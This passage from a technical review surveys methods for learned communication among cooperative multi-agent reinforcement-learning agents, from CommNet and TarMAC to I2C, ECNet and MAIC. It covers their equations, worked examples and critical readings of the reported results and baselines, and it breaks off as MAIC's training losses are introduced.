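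A lever-pulling test of CommNet shows how a weak baseline can inflate the apparent value of messages. Five agents, drawn from a pool of 500, each know only their own number and must each pull a different one of five levers. After reinforcement learning, CommNet covered 94 per cent of the levers, against 59 per cent for a team that could not communicate. But agents that pull levers at random cover 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, on average. The silent team therefore did worse than chance, and part of the 35-point gap reflects its poor training.

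Discrete messages can be nearly as influential as continuous ones. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured how well a small classifier could predict an agent's actions in Predator-Prey from the messages it received. Predictions were most accurate with continuous messages and slightly less accurate with strings of bits. This accuracy measures how strongly messages are tied to behaviour, not how much reward they add.

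### Encouraging senders to inform and receivers to listen

Eccles and colleagues looked for a way to break the deadlock between agents that learn separately, with no gradient passing from one to the other. They added a training signal for each side of the exchange. The first, for positive signalling, encourages a sender to produce different messages in different situations:

L = −λ H(m) + (H(m | x) − H₀)²

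H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(m) is the entropy of the sender's messages over all situations, and H(m | x) is their entropy given one particular history x. Training minimises L, so the first term, weighted by λ, encourages the sender to use all its symbols. The second keeps the entropy within any one situation near a target H₀, usually about half the maximum. The target is above zero because Eccles and colleagues found that pushing this entropy to zero led to poor solutions. They suspect that a sender with a nearly fixed code cannot gradually change to a better one.

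The second signal, for positive listening, encourages the receiver to let messages affect its actions:

L = −Σₐ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

Here π(a | x) is the receiver's probability of taking action a given its full history x, and x′ is the same history with the messages removed. A second function, π̄, learns to predict the receiver's average behavior without seeing the messages. The loss falls as the probabilities from π and π̄ become more different.

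Neither signal depends on the task, so a sender can satisfy the first by reporting useless facts, and a receiver can satisfy the second by responding wrongly. The signals are meant only to get agents using the channel, so that reward can then shape the protocol.

In the first test, the sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. The receiver saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. Without messages, the receiver could only guess the sender's digit and would be right one time in ten. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs in each setting and counted a run as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2. With reward alone, no run was good. Adding the listening signal raised the share of good runs to 88 per cent, adding the signalling signal raised it to 98 per cent, and adding both raised it to 100 per cent.

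They also calculated, throughout training, how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel. The receiver's possible gain rose first with the signalling loss, and the sender's rose first with the listening loss. This supports the explanation that training one agent with its loss gives the other something to learn from. Rewarding senders for influencing receivers did not help, probably because a sender can influence a receiver with symbols unrelated to what it saw.

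The second test, Treasure Hunt, involves many steps. One agent can easily find which of four tunnels contains treasure but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search. A run counted as good if it beat the best of 50 runs without messages. The two signals together increased the share of good runs from 28 to 94 per cent and the average reward from 12.45 to 15.14.

The two signals did not reliably lead to the best protocol. In the median run with both, the sender went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only whether the treasure was there, leaving the receiver to search the other three. The receiver did act on these reports. When the experimenters replaced the messages with the symbol for that tunnel, the receiver reached it after an average of 36 steps instead of 101.

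### Sending a description of what the agent sees

Another approach is to stop using reward to train the sender. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, have each agent compress its own observation into a short discrete message from which a decoder can recover the original. An image encoder first turns the observation o into a vector φ(o). The agent then learns its code by minimising the reconstruction error

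L = ‖φ(o) − φ̂(o)‖²

where φ̂(o) is the decoder's reconstruction from the message. Teammates do not need the decoder, because each learns from reward how to respond to the messages. The messages thus carry information about the sender's surroundings whether or not anyone is paying attention yet, and the receiver faces an ordinary learning problem.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with silent agents, with messages learned from reward, and with reward-trained messages plus the two signals from Eccles and colleagues. In the photo game, two agents each see a picture from one of ten categories and must identify the other's category. In the door task, two agents must open a red door before a blue one. In the search task, three agents must all reach a goal.

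| Method | Photo game (reward) | Door task (reward) | Search task (steps, fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward plus signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoded messages | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Each figure is an average over ten training runs. Adding reward-based training of the messages on top of the autoencoder worsened results in the first two tasks and left them about the same in the third. Lin and colleagues suggest that this training brings back the original problem of two agents having to discover a protocol together.

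Only some of these gains measure the value of information. In the photo game, a message is the only way to learn what the other agent saw, so any improvement over guessing must come from communication. In the door task, one agent could open both doors alone or see for itself that the red door was open. A team without messages could therefore score far above the silent team's 0.123, and the messages may have helped mainly by making a solution easier to find.

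Autoencoding also does not distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones, so messages sent over a narrow channel could describe the background and omit the one fact a teammate needs. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail where agents must be selective.

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents that do not share a reward. In their method, MARL-CPC (the last three letters stand for collective predictive coding), agent i maximises

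Jᵢ = E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − KL(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

where xᵢ is its observation, mᵢ its own message and m the set of all agents' messages. The first term is high when the agent can reconstruct its observation from the full set of messages, which gives it a reason to put that observation into its own. The second is a penalty for straying from a fixed distribution P(mᵢ) over messages, here a uniform one. Leaving out the penalty and reconstructing only from the agent's own message gives the method of Lin and colleagues. Each agent learns its actions from its own reward, but this reward has no effect on how it encodes messages.

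In one test, two agents each choose left or right and receive 1 for the correct side or −0.1 for the wrong one. Only one agent knows the correct side, and it gains nothing by telling the other. If the other agent guesses, their combined reward averages 1.45. Agents that treated messages as actions did no better than silent agents. With MARL-CPC, the combined reward came close to the maximum of 2.

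In another test, one agent can see where treasure lies on a 4 × 4 grid but never receives any reward, while its partner has to dig for the treasure. MARL-CPC again outperformed both silent agents and agents that learned messages as actions. Replacing the trained agents' messages with random symbols or zeros significantly reduced performance in both tests. When Yoshida and Taniguchi changed the first test so that the agents earned a reward only if both were right, agents that treated messages as actions did learn to communicate, but they learned more slowly and reached a lower final reward than MARL-CPC.

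The designers gave every agent a separate objective that makes it share information and that its reward can't override, so the experiments do not show that selfish agents discover a reason to share. The agents also never had to choose which facts mattered, because the channels were large enough for a sender to report everything. The first test had five symbols for at most three different observations, and the second had 20 symbols for 16 treasure locations.

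### Emergent messages against explicit plans

An agent could report what it intends to do instead of what it sees. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compared this approach with a protocol that emerges from reward. Two agents on a grid must each occupy a different goal within 200 steps. They receive 1 for succeeding, lose 0.10 if both stand on the same goal, and lose 0.01 per step.

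In the emergent version, each agent's network outputs a move and a bit, which its teammate receives on the next step. Hill and colleagues first trained such a pair on a 6 × 6 grid where both agents could see everything. The messages were clearly related to behaviour, with one agent moving up 13.5 per cent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5 per cent after a 1. However, the sender's bit and the receiver's move both depend on positions that both agents can see, so they could be correlated even if the receiver ignored the bit.

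A message ablation tests more directly whether the agents rely on the channel. Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0 after training and ran the same agents again.

| View of the 6 × 6 grid | Success with messages | Success with messages blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| Partial (range 3) | 31.89% | 30.26% |

With a full view, the average number of steps rose only from 4.39 to 4.43. Hill and colleagues interpret these results as confirmation that the agents use their messages to coordinate. The differences are so small that the messages can have contributed very little, and without error bars or a number of training runs, even their direction is uncertain. The slightly larger drop under partial view is what one would expect if messages were filling in missing information, but it is only 1.6 percentage points. (Blanking also measures only how far these agents rely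 on messages, not how well a team trained without any would do.)

In the plan-based version, an agent encodes its observation and the last message it received, then simulates three steps ahead. At each step, it samples an action from its policy, and a second network predicts the next internal state. An attention layer condenses this sequence into a message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. Hill and colleagues tested both versions on larger grids where agents could see only two cells away.

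| Grid | No messages | One emergent bit | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Hill and colleagues conclude that engineered plans scale better than emergent messages. The gap is very large, but the two versions differ in more than the content of the message. A plan message can carry 24 bits and an emergent message only one, and the network that produces the plan message has more layers. A larger channel alone did not help the emergent agents, which exceeded 1 per cent success only when the message was a single symbol with two or three values. A closer comparison would send an encoding of the current observation through the same 24-bit channel, using a network of the same size.

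It is also unclear whether the messages contain plans. Training uses only the task's reward, with no term that compares the simulated states with what happens next. The simulation could therefore have become extra layers that help compose messages but do not predict anything.

The zero in the first column is also suspicious. Hill and colleagues take it to show that the task requires communication, but a simple rule would solve it without messages. Each agent could walk a fixed loop that passes within sight of every cell and stop on the first goal its teammate is not occupying, with one agent giving way if they arrive together. Even a loop through all 100 cells of the smaller grid takes only half the available time. The silent baseline failed to learn such a policy, so its score is weak evidence of how much the messages help.

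### Teaching agents a language

The protocols so far leave the meaning of each symbol to training. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give agents a small human-made language instead. In Predator-Prey, a hand-written program, the oracle, labels observations with phrases such as "Prey North". The agents learn to produce these descriptions while they learn to hunt. For an observation o and a correct description made up of words t₁, t₂ and so on, the captioning loss is

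L = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | o, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

which is small when the agent gives each correct word a high probability. A second, contrastive loss trains the agent to understand messages. It pulls the internal encodings of matching observations and descriptions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The usual reinforcement-learning losses train the agent's actions.

Toquebiau and colleagues tested these agents on five tasks, including Predator-Prey, foraging and a game in which each agent knows only its partner's target. Over seven runs per method, the language-trained agents reached higher final performance in every task than silent agents and three kinds of agents with emergent messages, one of which used autoencoding. The language-trained agents sent an average of 1.19 words per message, while the agents with emergent messages sent two or four continuous numbers. In a task where two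 agents had to find landmarks of the same colour, the language-trained agents learned slowly at first, and agents with plain emergent messages nearly matched them.

These comparisons don't separate the benefit of exchanging words from the benefit of learning them, so Toquebiau and colleagues trained further versions on Predator-Prey. Agents that learned the language but sent nothing did better than ordinary silent agents. When the oracle wrote all the messages, agents trained on the language also outperformed agents that received the same perfect messages without that training.

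The silent agents could improve because the language losses also train the part of the network that processes observations. To produce the words "Prey North", the network must extract the prey's location from its observations, and the agent needs the same information to catch the prey. The labels therefore give a frequent, direct training signal about which features matter, while the reward signal is delayed and noisy. The labels also contain the designers' knowledge of the task, since Toquebiau and colleagues chose a vocabulary that covers only relevant objects and directions.

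The total advantage over ordinary silent agents thus has two parts. The difference between the ordinary and language-trained silent teams measures the benefit of better representations, and the difference between language-trained agents with and without a channel measures the benefit of exchanging messages. Both were positive in this experiment. Without the silent language-trained team for comparison, researchers would attribute the whole improvement to communication.

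Agents that sent their complete raw observations did worse than all the versions that sent words, even though the raw observations contained more information. Toquebiau and colleagues attribute this to the lack of compression, which makes it harder for receivers to learn how to use a message.

### Letting a language model write the protocol

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, hand the choice of content to a large language model. Their method, LMAC, works in four stages:

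1. The language model reads a description of the task and of each number in the state and the observations. It writes a program that turns the agents' observation histories into a message for each agent.
2. A decoder learns to reconstruct the full state from an agent's history, with and without the message, using 5,000 recorded episodes. A quantity counts as recovered if its squared error is below a threshold. The language model receives the recovery rates and adds missing information to the program.
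3. The language model receives figures on how unequally the agents recover each quantity, and revises the program again to reduce the differences.
4. The agents train with QMIX, using the finished program to produce their messages. A further network compresses each message together with the agent's own history before the agent chooses an action.

The agents don't use the language model while they act, which limits the computation it requires. On a StarCraft map where ten Banelings have to find a Roach, the first program broadcast the Roach's position relative to the Overseer, which was of limited use to a Baneling that didn't know where the Overseer was. The first revision added information about the Overseer's own position, and the second added a fixed reference point and the identities of the teammates each agent could see.

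On four StarCraft maps that require communication, the average win rate rose from 68.5 per cent with the first program to 77.8 per cent after one revision and 82.9 per cent after a second. Programs from five different language models achieved between 79.8 and 82.9 per cent, so the result did not depend heavily on the choice of model. Removing a loss that discourages redundant information in the compressed message lowered the rate to 66.5 per cent, a drop about as large as that from undoing both revisions. The network that reads the messages therefore matters as much as refining their content. In a separate test, Bae and colleagues applied the same training process to the message designs of earlier methods, and the language model's messages still did better.

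They also tested LMAC on SMACv2, where the types and positions of units change from battle to battle. The table shows win rates for the game's three factions, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without messages | 61.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| Agents share all their observations | 18.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| QMIX with the full state at run time | 64.8% | 56.4% | 40.1% |
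| LMAC | 67.9% | 58.0% | 42.2% |

LMAC beat QMIX without communication by between 6 and 10 percentage points. It also came out slightly ahead of agents that could see the full state, although these differences are within about one standard deviation. If the differences are real, they would have to come from how the network selects and compresses its input, since the full state already contains all the information about the current situation. The language-trained agents similarly improved without sending any messages. Sharing every observation cut the Terran team's win rate to less than a third of its rate without communication.

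## How agents decide when to send and whom to address

The StarCraft teams that shared every observation did far worse than teams that shared nothing. An optimal policy would ignore the observations it didn't need, but an agent that is still learning first has to find out which ones those are.

Suppose a car needs one bit from one other car, but nine cars each send it a bit. The useful bit has two possible values, while the nine together have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. An agent with a table of Q-values would have to learn about each combination separately. A neural network can generalise across them, but it has only a noisy reward from which to learn that eight of the bits don't matter. Some of those eight bits will coincide with good outcomes by chance, and the network will respond to them until more experience corrects it. The number of messages also grows quickly. If every agent messages every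 other agent, n agents send n(n − 1) messages per step, which is 20 for five agents and 2,450 for fifty.

A small test in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* varied how far the cars in Traffic Junction could see. Teams trained with QMIX did better when cars saw one cell away than when they saw nothing or everything. The extra information came from the cars' own view, but messages enlarge the policy's input in the same way.

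Teams can limit this message overload by deciding whether each agent sends a message, which agents communicate as a group, and how much weight each receiver gives each message.

### Whether to speak

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, added a gate to CommNet's averaged messages. In their system, IC3Net, agent j computes a gate gⱼ, which is 1 or 0, from its memory hⱼ. Agent i then receives

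cᵢ = (1 / (J − 1)) × C Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼhⱼ

where J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix. An agent with a closed gate adds only zeros to the average. Because the gate is a yes-or-no choice, IC3Net trains it by trial and error with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when a high return follows it. Each agent learns from its own reward instead of the team's.

Singh and colleagues studied the gate in a version of Predator-Prey where the prey was also a learning agent and earned reward until a predator found it. The prey learned to stay silent. When each predator's reward rose with the number of predators that had reached the prey, the predators communicated almost constantly. When they had to split a fixed reward, they communicated while searching and stopped once they reached the prey.

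Agents' use of the gate thus depended on their incentives, but fully cooperative teams had little need for it. Singh and colleagues' preliminary tests suggested that such teams learn faster with the gate fixed open, and the researchers kept it open in Traffic Junction. At medium difficulty, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3 per cent of episodes, against 54.3 per cent for CommNet and 3.4 per cent for cars that didn't communicate. The gate can't explain the 35-point lead over CommNet, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the individual rewards.

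*When to Communicate* criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box because it learns from reward alone and does not represent uncertainty. The paper proposes basing the decision to send on how much the agents' beliefs differ. This gate would be easier to inspect, but it could still send useless messages, as it would in the matching game.

### Which agents form a group

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduces ATOC, a method in which agents form temporary groups to communicate. Each agent's network turns its observation into a "thought", a vector that encodes what the agent sees and what it is inclined to do. Every 15 steps, a second network uses the thought to determine whether the agent should start a group. If so, the agent recruits a limited number of the agents it can see, giving priority to those no one else has recruited and then to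 the nearest. A recurrent network combines the members' thoughts and returns a result to each of them. An agent that belongs to two groups carries information from the first to the second.

The network that starts groups learns from estimated Q-values. For a group G that agent i started, training compares the actions a that the members chose after talking with the actions ā that they would have chosen alone:

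ΔQᵢ = (1 / |G|) × Σⱼ∈G [ Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) − Q(oⱼ, āⱼ) ]

The more communication helps a group, the more ATOC's training encourages agents to form groups in similar situations. At the end of an episode, ATOC rescales the measured benefits into training targets, with the smallest becoming 0 and the largest becoming 1. Because the targets are relative, a group that communication helped can still get a 0 if every other group benefited more, and a group that it harmed can get a 1 if every other group was harmed more.

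Jiang and Lu tested ATOC with 50 agents that had to spread out over 50 landmarks without colliding. Each agent saw its three nearest teammates and four landmarks. ATOC earned a higher average reward than CommNet and a version of ATOC without communication. But its agents choose partners mainly by distance, so an agent can't choose a distant teammate that has the information it needs.

### Whose message matters to whom

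Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, match messages to receivers by content. Agent i broadcasts a signature kᵢ, which indicates whom the message concerns, and a value vᵢ, which holds the content. Receiver j computes a query qⱼ from its memory, and the match between query and signature sets the attention weight:

αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ · kᵢ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qⱼ · kₗ / √d)

cⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the signature, 16 in most of the experiments, and cⱼ is the summary the receiver uses. Suppose the products of a receiver's query with three signatures are 8, 0 and 0. Dividing by √16 gives 2, 0 and 0, and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the task's reward can train signatures, queries and values together.

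In one of Das and colleagues' tests, four agents with narrow views each had to find an area of an assigned colour. When one agent passed over the blue area, the agent looking for blue began to give that agent's message a high weight, and later reached the area. The message's signature probably encoded the colour, and its value probably encoded the location.

TarMAC does not reduce traffic, since every agent still broadcasts at every step. Its weights always add up to 1, so a receiver can't lower them all at once, although it can put most of the weight on its own message. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried independent weights that could all be near zero. In teams with gates, this helped in a game about sharing a secret, but not reliably in Predator-Prey.

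### Learning whom to ask

*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) presents I2C, a method in which the receiver starts the exchange. An agent uses its own observation to decide which of the teammates in view to ask, and those teammates reply with their observations before anyone acts.

To learn who is worth asking, I2C uses a critic, a network that estimates the joint Q-value Q(a, o) from everyone's actions a and observations o and is available only in training. The procedure measures how much agent j's action matters to agent i's choice:

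1. Hold the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ fixed and convert the Q-values of agent i's actions into probabilities, where λ sets how strongly they favour high Q-values: P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, o) = exp(λQ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, o)) / Σ exp(λQ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, o)).
2. Treat agent j's action as unknown. Compute a probability for every pair of actions by i and j in the same way, then add up the probabilities over j's actions. This gives P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢⱼ, o), where a₋ᵢⱼ leaves out both agents.
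3. Measure j's influence on i as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the second distribution to the first: I = Σ P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, o) log [P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢ, o) / P(aᵢ | a₋ᵢⱼ, o)].
4. Label the pair 1 if I is at least a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise.
5. Train a "prior network" to predict this label from agent i's own observation and agent j's identity.

At run time only the prior network remains, and agent i asks the teammates that it marks as influential.

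Suppose two robots meet in a passage. The joint Q-value is 2 if both keep to the same side and 0 if they collide, and λ is 1. If the other robot keeps left, the first distribution gives "left" a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If the other robot's action is unknown, the probability is 0.5. The influence is about 0.33, so with a threshold of 0.2 the robot would learn to ask. If the robots are in separate passages, the other's action makes no difference, so the influence is zero.

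The measure misses information that only a teammate has, because both distributions already condition on every agent's observations and the influence reflects only the teammate's actions. In Speaker-Listener, only the speaker knows the target, but it can't move. Its actions don't affect the listener's best move, so its influence is zero, and I2C would teach the listener not to ask the speaker.

Ding and colleagues first tested I2C with seven agents that had to occupy seven landmarks. Each agent saw its three nearest teammates and three nearest landmarks. The baseline without messages was MADDPG, the method they built I2C on.

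| Whom agents ask | Average reward | Landmarks occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates chosen by I2C | −0.73 | 6.13 |
| Everyone in view | −1.08 | 4.69 |
| Teammates chosen at random | −1.30 | 4.79 |
| Nobody (MADDPG) | −1.26 | 4.25 |

Asking selected teammates worked better than asking everyone in view, which supports the idea that surplus messages do harm. The third row does not prove Ding and colleagues' further claim that useless information can make a team do worse than no communication. The difference from MADDPG in reward is far smaller than the spread between test runs, and the agents that asked at random occupied more landmarks. The stronger finding is that I2C beat random asking with about the same number of messages. I2C agents asked more than 80 per cent of the teammates in view early in an episode, when they were choosing landmarks, and about 10 per cent at the end.

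In a Predator-Prey task with three fast-moving prey, I2C used 48 per cent of the possible exchanges and scored −0.83, compared with −0.88 for asking everyone and −0.98 for no communication. In Traffic Junction, Ding and colleagues attached I2C to TarMAC and measured the influence of the received messages instead of the teammates' actions. On the medium map, communication fell by about 34 per cent while the success rate stayed about the same, at 97.9 per cent compared with 97.6. On the hard map, communication fell by about 37 per cent and the success rate rose from 89.2 to 92.2 per cent. Cars mostly asked before entering a junction and seldom after leaving one.

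### Paying for information, asking when unsure, repeating only news

Three methods from 2019 and 2020 cut traffic by other means. NDQ puts a price on information. Its training, as *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) summarises it, maximises the mutual information between messages and actions while minimising the messages' entropy. In simplified form, the objective is

I(A; M) − β H(M)

The first term is how much message M reveals about the choice of action A, H(M) is the message's entropy, or unpredictability, and β is the weight of the penalty on that entropy. In the coin game, a message that reports the coin carries one bit of relevant information and has one bit of entropy. Adding a random second bit doubles the penalty but adds no relevant information. Training therefore pushes irrelevant parts of a message towards a constant, and the team can then leave them out.

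In VBC, an agent requests messages only when it is unsure which action is best. If its best action has a Q-value of 9 and its second-best has 2, messages probably won't change its choice, so it acts without requesting any. If the values are 5.1 and 5.0, the gap falls below a threshold and the agent broadcasts a request. Each reply contains one number per action, which the receiver adds to its Q-values. Adding 3 to both values wouldn't change which action is best, but adding 0 to the first and 1 to the second would. A teammate therefore replies only if the variance of these numbers exceeds a second threshold. Ding and colleagues point out that VBC works only with methods such as QMIX, which build the team's value from individual Q-values.

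An agent's situation often changes little from one step to the next, and TMC uses this to send fewer messages. Training penalises large changes between an agent's successive messages. At run time, the agent sends a message only if it differs enough from the last one it sent; otherwise, receivers reuse the old one. A scout watching a stationary enemy can then report it once instead of at every step. The risk is that a small but important change in the message falls below the threshold.

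### Can a price on messages teach silence?

Penalizing messages early in training can keep agents from learning to communicate. Suppose that a message reduces the return by 1 in the coin game, where a working protocol raises the return from 5 to 10. At first the sender's symbols are random and don't help the receiver, so closing the gate immediately raises the return by 1. The receiver then gets no messages, so training can't give them a meaning. The team's return stays at 5, although a working protocol would have raised it to 9 after the penalty.

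Vijay and colleagues ran into this failure when they trained a gate on the task's reward minus a penalty λ for every message. Their solution, ECNet, removes the penalty in half of the training episodes and tells the agents which kind of episode they are in. The agents can develop a protocol when there is no penalty, then learn which messages are worth sending when there is one.

In the Secret game, one of five agents knows which of 20 actions earns a reward, and a single broadcast is enough to share it. Using TarMAC with independent weights and no gate, each agent sent 76 messages per episode. With a gate but no penalty for sending, the informed agent sent 64 messages and the others sent 46 each. Adding the penalty reduced this to about 6 from the informed agent and none from the others, while the uninformed agents' reward fell only from 17.9 to 17.1 out of 20. Including training episodes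 without the penalty generally improved results, and with one way of training the gate, CommNet agents communicated only when these episodes were included.

The effect of the communication penalty depended heavily on the network. Vijay and colleagues also trained ten predators that all had to reach one prey on a 20 × 20 grid. The table shows results for one of their two methods of training the gate.

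| Network and penalty per message | Success | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 14% | 0 |
| TarMAC, no gate | 81% | 711 |
| TarMAC, penalty 0.001 | 83% | 182 |
| TarMAC, penalty 0.01 | 21% | 7 |
| CommNet, no gate | 79% | 711 |
| CommNet, penalty 0.001 | 50% | 89 |
| CommNet, penalty 0.01 | 59% | 25 |

Vijay and colleagues conclude that ECNet can cut communication by 75 per cent without loss. At the lower penalty, this is true of TarMAC, but CommNet lost 29 percentage points.

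They also compared learned gates with gates that open at random, in a task where two agents each had to reach a destination that only the other knew. With constant communication, the agents took 14.8 steps on average. With ETC-Net, an earlier method that learns the messages first and then the gate, they sent messages 46 per cent of the time and took 16.5 steps. With a random gate that opened half the time, they took 18.7 steps, which is within the wide variation of ETC-Net's result. Learning clearly helped when messages were scarcer. The agents took 16.4 steps with ECNet's gate open 29 per cent of the time, against 22.2 with a random gate open 30 per cent of the time.

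The objection about silence therefore holds for a gate that learns alongside the messages and is penalized for sending them from the start. Episodes without this penalty reduce the risk of silence but don't remove it. When Vijay and colleagues gave agents a separate gate for each teammate, one version with TarMAC still sent no messages in a game that required them. Training the messages first, as ETC-Net does, avoids this problem, but the messages then can't adapt to the final gate. I2C can also avoid it, because its labels can come from a critic from a team without messages.

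### Success per unit of entropy

Recent work has tried to make economy part of the measure of success. Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define three indices:

- The entropy index is the average entropy of the messages divided by the success rate, H / S. Lower is better.
- The specialisation index is the average similarity between different agents' messages divided by the success rate. Lower is better.
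- The topology index is the success rate divided by the number of messages, S / C. Higher is better.

Zhang and colleagues calculate entropy from the relative sizes of a message's components, whereas the usual entropy depends on how often a sender uses each message. For a message with components m₁, m₂ and so on, they take each component's share of the total size, pₖ = |mₖ| / Σ|m|, and compute H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. The message (1, 1, 1, 1) has an entropy of 2 bits, while (4, 0, 0, 0) and (9, 0, 0, 0) both have an entropy of zero, even though a sender could convey information by switching between them. The index measures how concentrated a message is in a few components, and a low value doesn't mean that the message carries little information or takes fewer bits to transmit.

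Zhang and colleagues added modified versions of the first two indices to the training loss of five methods: CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC. The last two learn a graph of who talks to whom. In Traffic Junction with five cars, success rates rose for all five methods, from 72–96 per cent to 95–100 per cent. Success per message also rose, but almost entirely because success rates did. Dividing the reported success rates by the topology index shows that only CommNet sent noticeably fewer messages, by about 10 per cent.

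In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) tested the entropy term alone and counted the messages directly. They also trained teams without the entropy term that exchanged two rounds of messages before each action. The table gives the highest success rate reached in training, averaged over three runs, and the number of messages per epoch at the end of training.

| Method | One round | One round with entropy term | Two rounds |
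|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 90.4%, 832,000 | 100%, 771,000 | 100%, 1,537,000 |
| CommNet | 74.8%, 821,000 | 91.6%, 765,000 | 99.9%, 1,478,000 |
| TarMAC | 78.9%, 958,000 | 98.3%, 965,000 | 99.5%, 1,920,000 |
| GA-Comm | 97.5%, 774,000 | 96.2%, 772,000 | 96.1%, 1,537,000 |
| IC3Net | 87.4%, 682,000 | 99.8%, 699,000 | 100%, 1,383,000 |

MAGIC and CommNet succeeded more often and sent fewer messages. TarMAC and IC3Net also succeeded more often but sent slightly more messages, and GA-Comm's results barely changed. This makes sense because the entropy term changes the content of messages but does not directly encourage agents to send fewer. The term probably helps mainly by making messages easier to learn from, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

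Success and limiting traffic conflict most clearly when a team could use a second round of communication. The second round gave CommNet a success rate 8 percentage points higher than the entropy term did, but nearly doubled the traffic. It did not improve MAGIC's success rate. Trying too hard to limit traffic can also lower success. With one of the stronger settings of the entropy term, IC3Net's success rate dropped and varied widely between runs.

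The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Without the entropy term, CommNet's success rate had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across three runs. IC3Net with two rounds reached 88 per cent in the 2025 experiments and almost 100 per cent in the 2026 ones, a difference about as large as the gain from adding the entropy term to IC3Net with one round.

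## Incentives between agents: messages that shift choices and rewards that are passed on

Gates and attention weights control which messages reach a receiver, but the receiver still has to learn what each message implies for its own actions. A sender can take over part of that work by sending a score for each of the receiver's possible actions, which the receiver adds to its own Q-values. Researchers call such scores incentives, but they also use the word for two kinds of reward that work differently:

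| Kind of incentive | What it changes | When behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive message | the receiver's Q-values for its current choice | at once |
| Influence bonus | the reward of an agent that affects what others do | only through learning |
| Incentive payment | the reward of the agent that receives it | only through learning |

Timing matters in the coin game because a message reaches the receiver before it answers, while a reward arrives afterwards. A receiver that can't see the coin gives heads and tails a Q-value of 5 each. If the sender's message adds (+1, −1) to these values when the coin shows heads and (−1, +1) when it shows tails, the receiver always names the right side and the team earns 10. A reward comes too late to help with the current answer. It could teach the receiver to name heads more often, but the expected return would stay at 5.

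### How MAIC builds an incentive message

In 2022, Yuan, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, presented a method called MAIC. They argue that ordinary messages make learning harder by enlarging the input to the receiver's policy. An MAIC agent's own network takes in only its observations and its last action, and messages enter after the network has produced its Q-values. At each time step, four things happen:

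1. **Agent i models each teammate.** From its history τᵢ and the identity dⱼ of teammate j, a network computes the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The agent draws a vector zᵢⱼ from this distribution, which is meant to capture what j is likely to do.
2. **It scores the teammate's actions.** Another network computes vᵢⱼ = f(τᵢ, zᵢⱼ), which contains one number for each action.
3. **It weights the scores.** The agent computes a query qᵢ from its history and a key kᵢⱼ from zᵢⱼ. The weight is αᵢⱼ = exp(λ qᵢ · kᵢⱼ) / Σₗ≠ᵢ exp(λ qᵢ · kᵢₗ), where λ controls how sharply the weights differ. The message is mᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼvᵢⱼ.
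4. **The receiver adds up its messages.** Agent j picks the action with the highest total:

Qⱼ(τⱼ, a) = Qⱼˡᵒᶜᵃˡ(τⱼ, a) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ mᵢⱼ(a)

Suppose a receiver's local values for two actions are (2.0, 1.5) and a teammate's scores for them are (−1, +1). If the receiver multiplies the scores by a weight of 0.8 and adds them to its own values, the totals are (1.2, 2.3), so it switches to the second action. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are (1.9, 1.6), and it stays with the first. The receiver switches only when the weight exceeds 0.25.

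In TarMAC, each receiver divides its attention among senders, whereas in MAIC, each sender divides a total weight of 1 among its teammates, so it can't give all of them a high weight at once.

### How MAIC learns

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_TD + λₘLₘ + λ꜀L꜀

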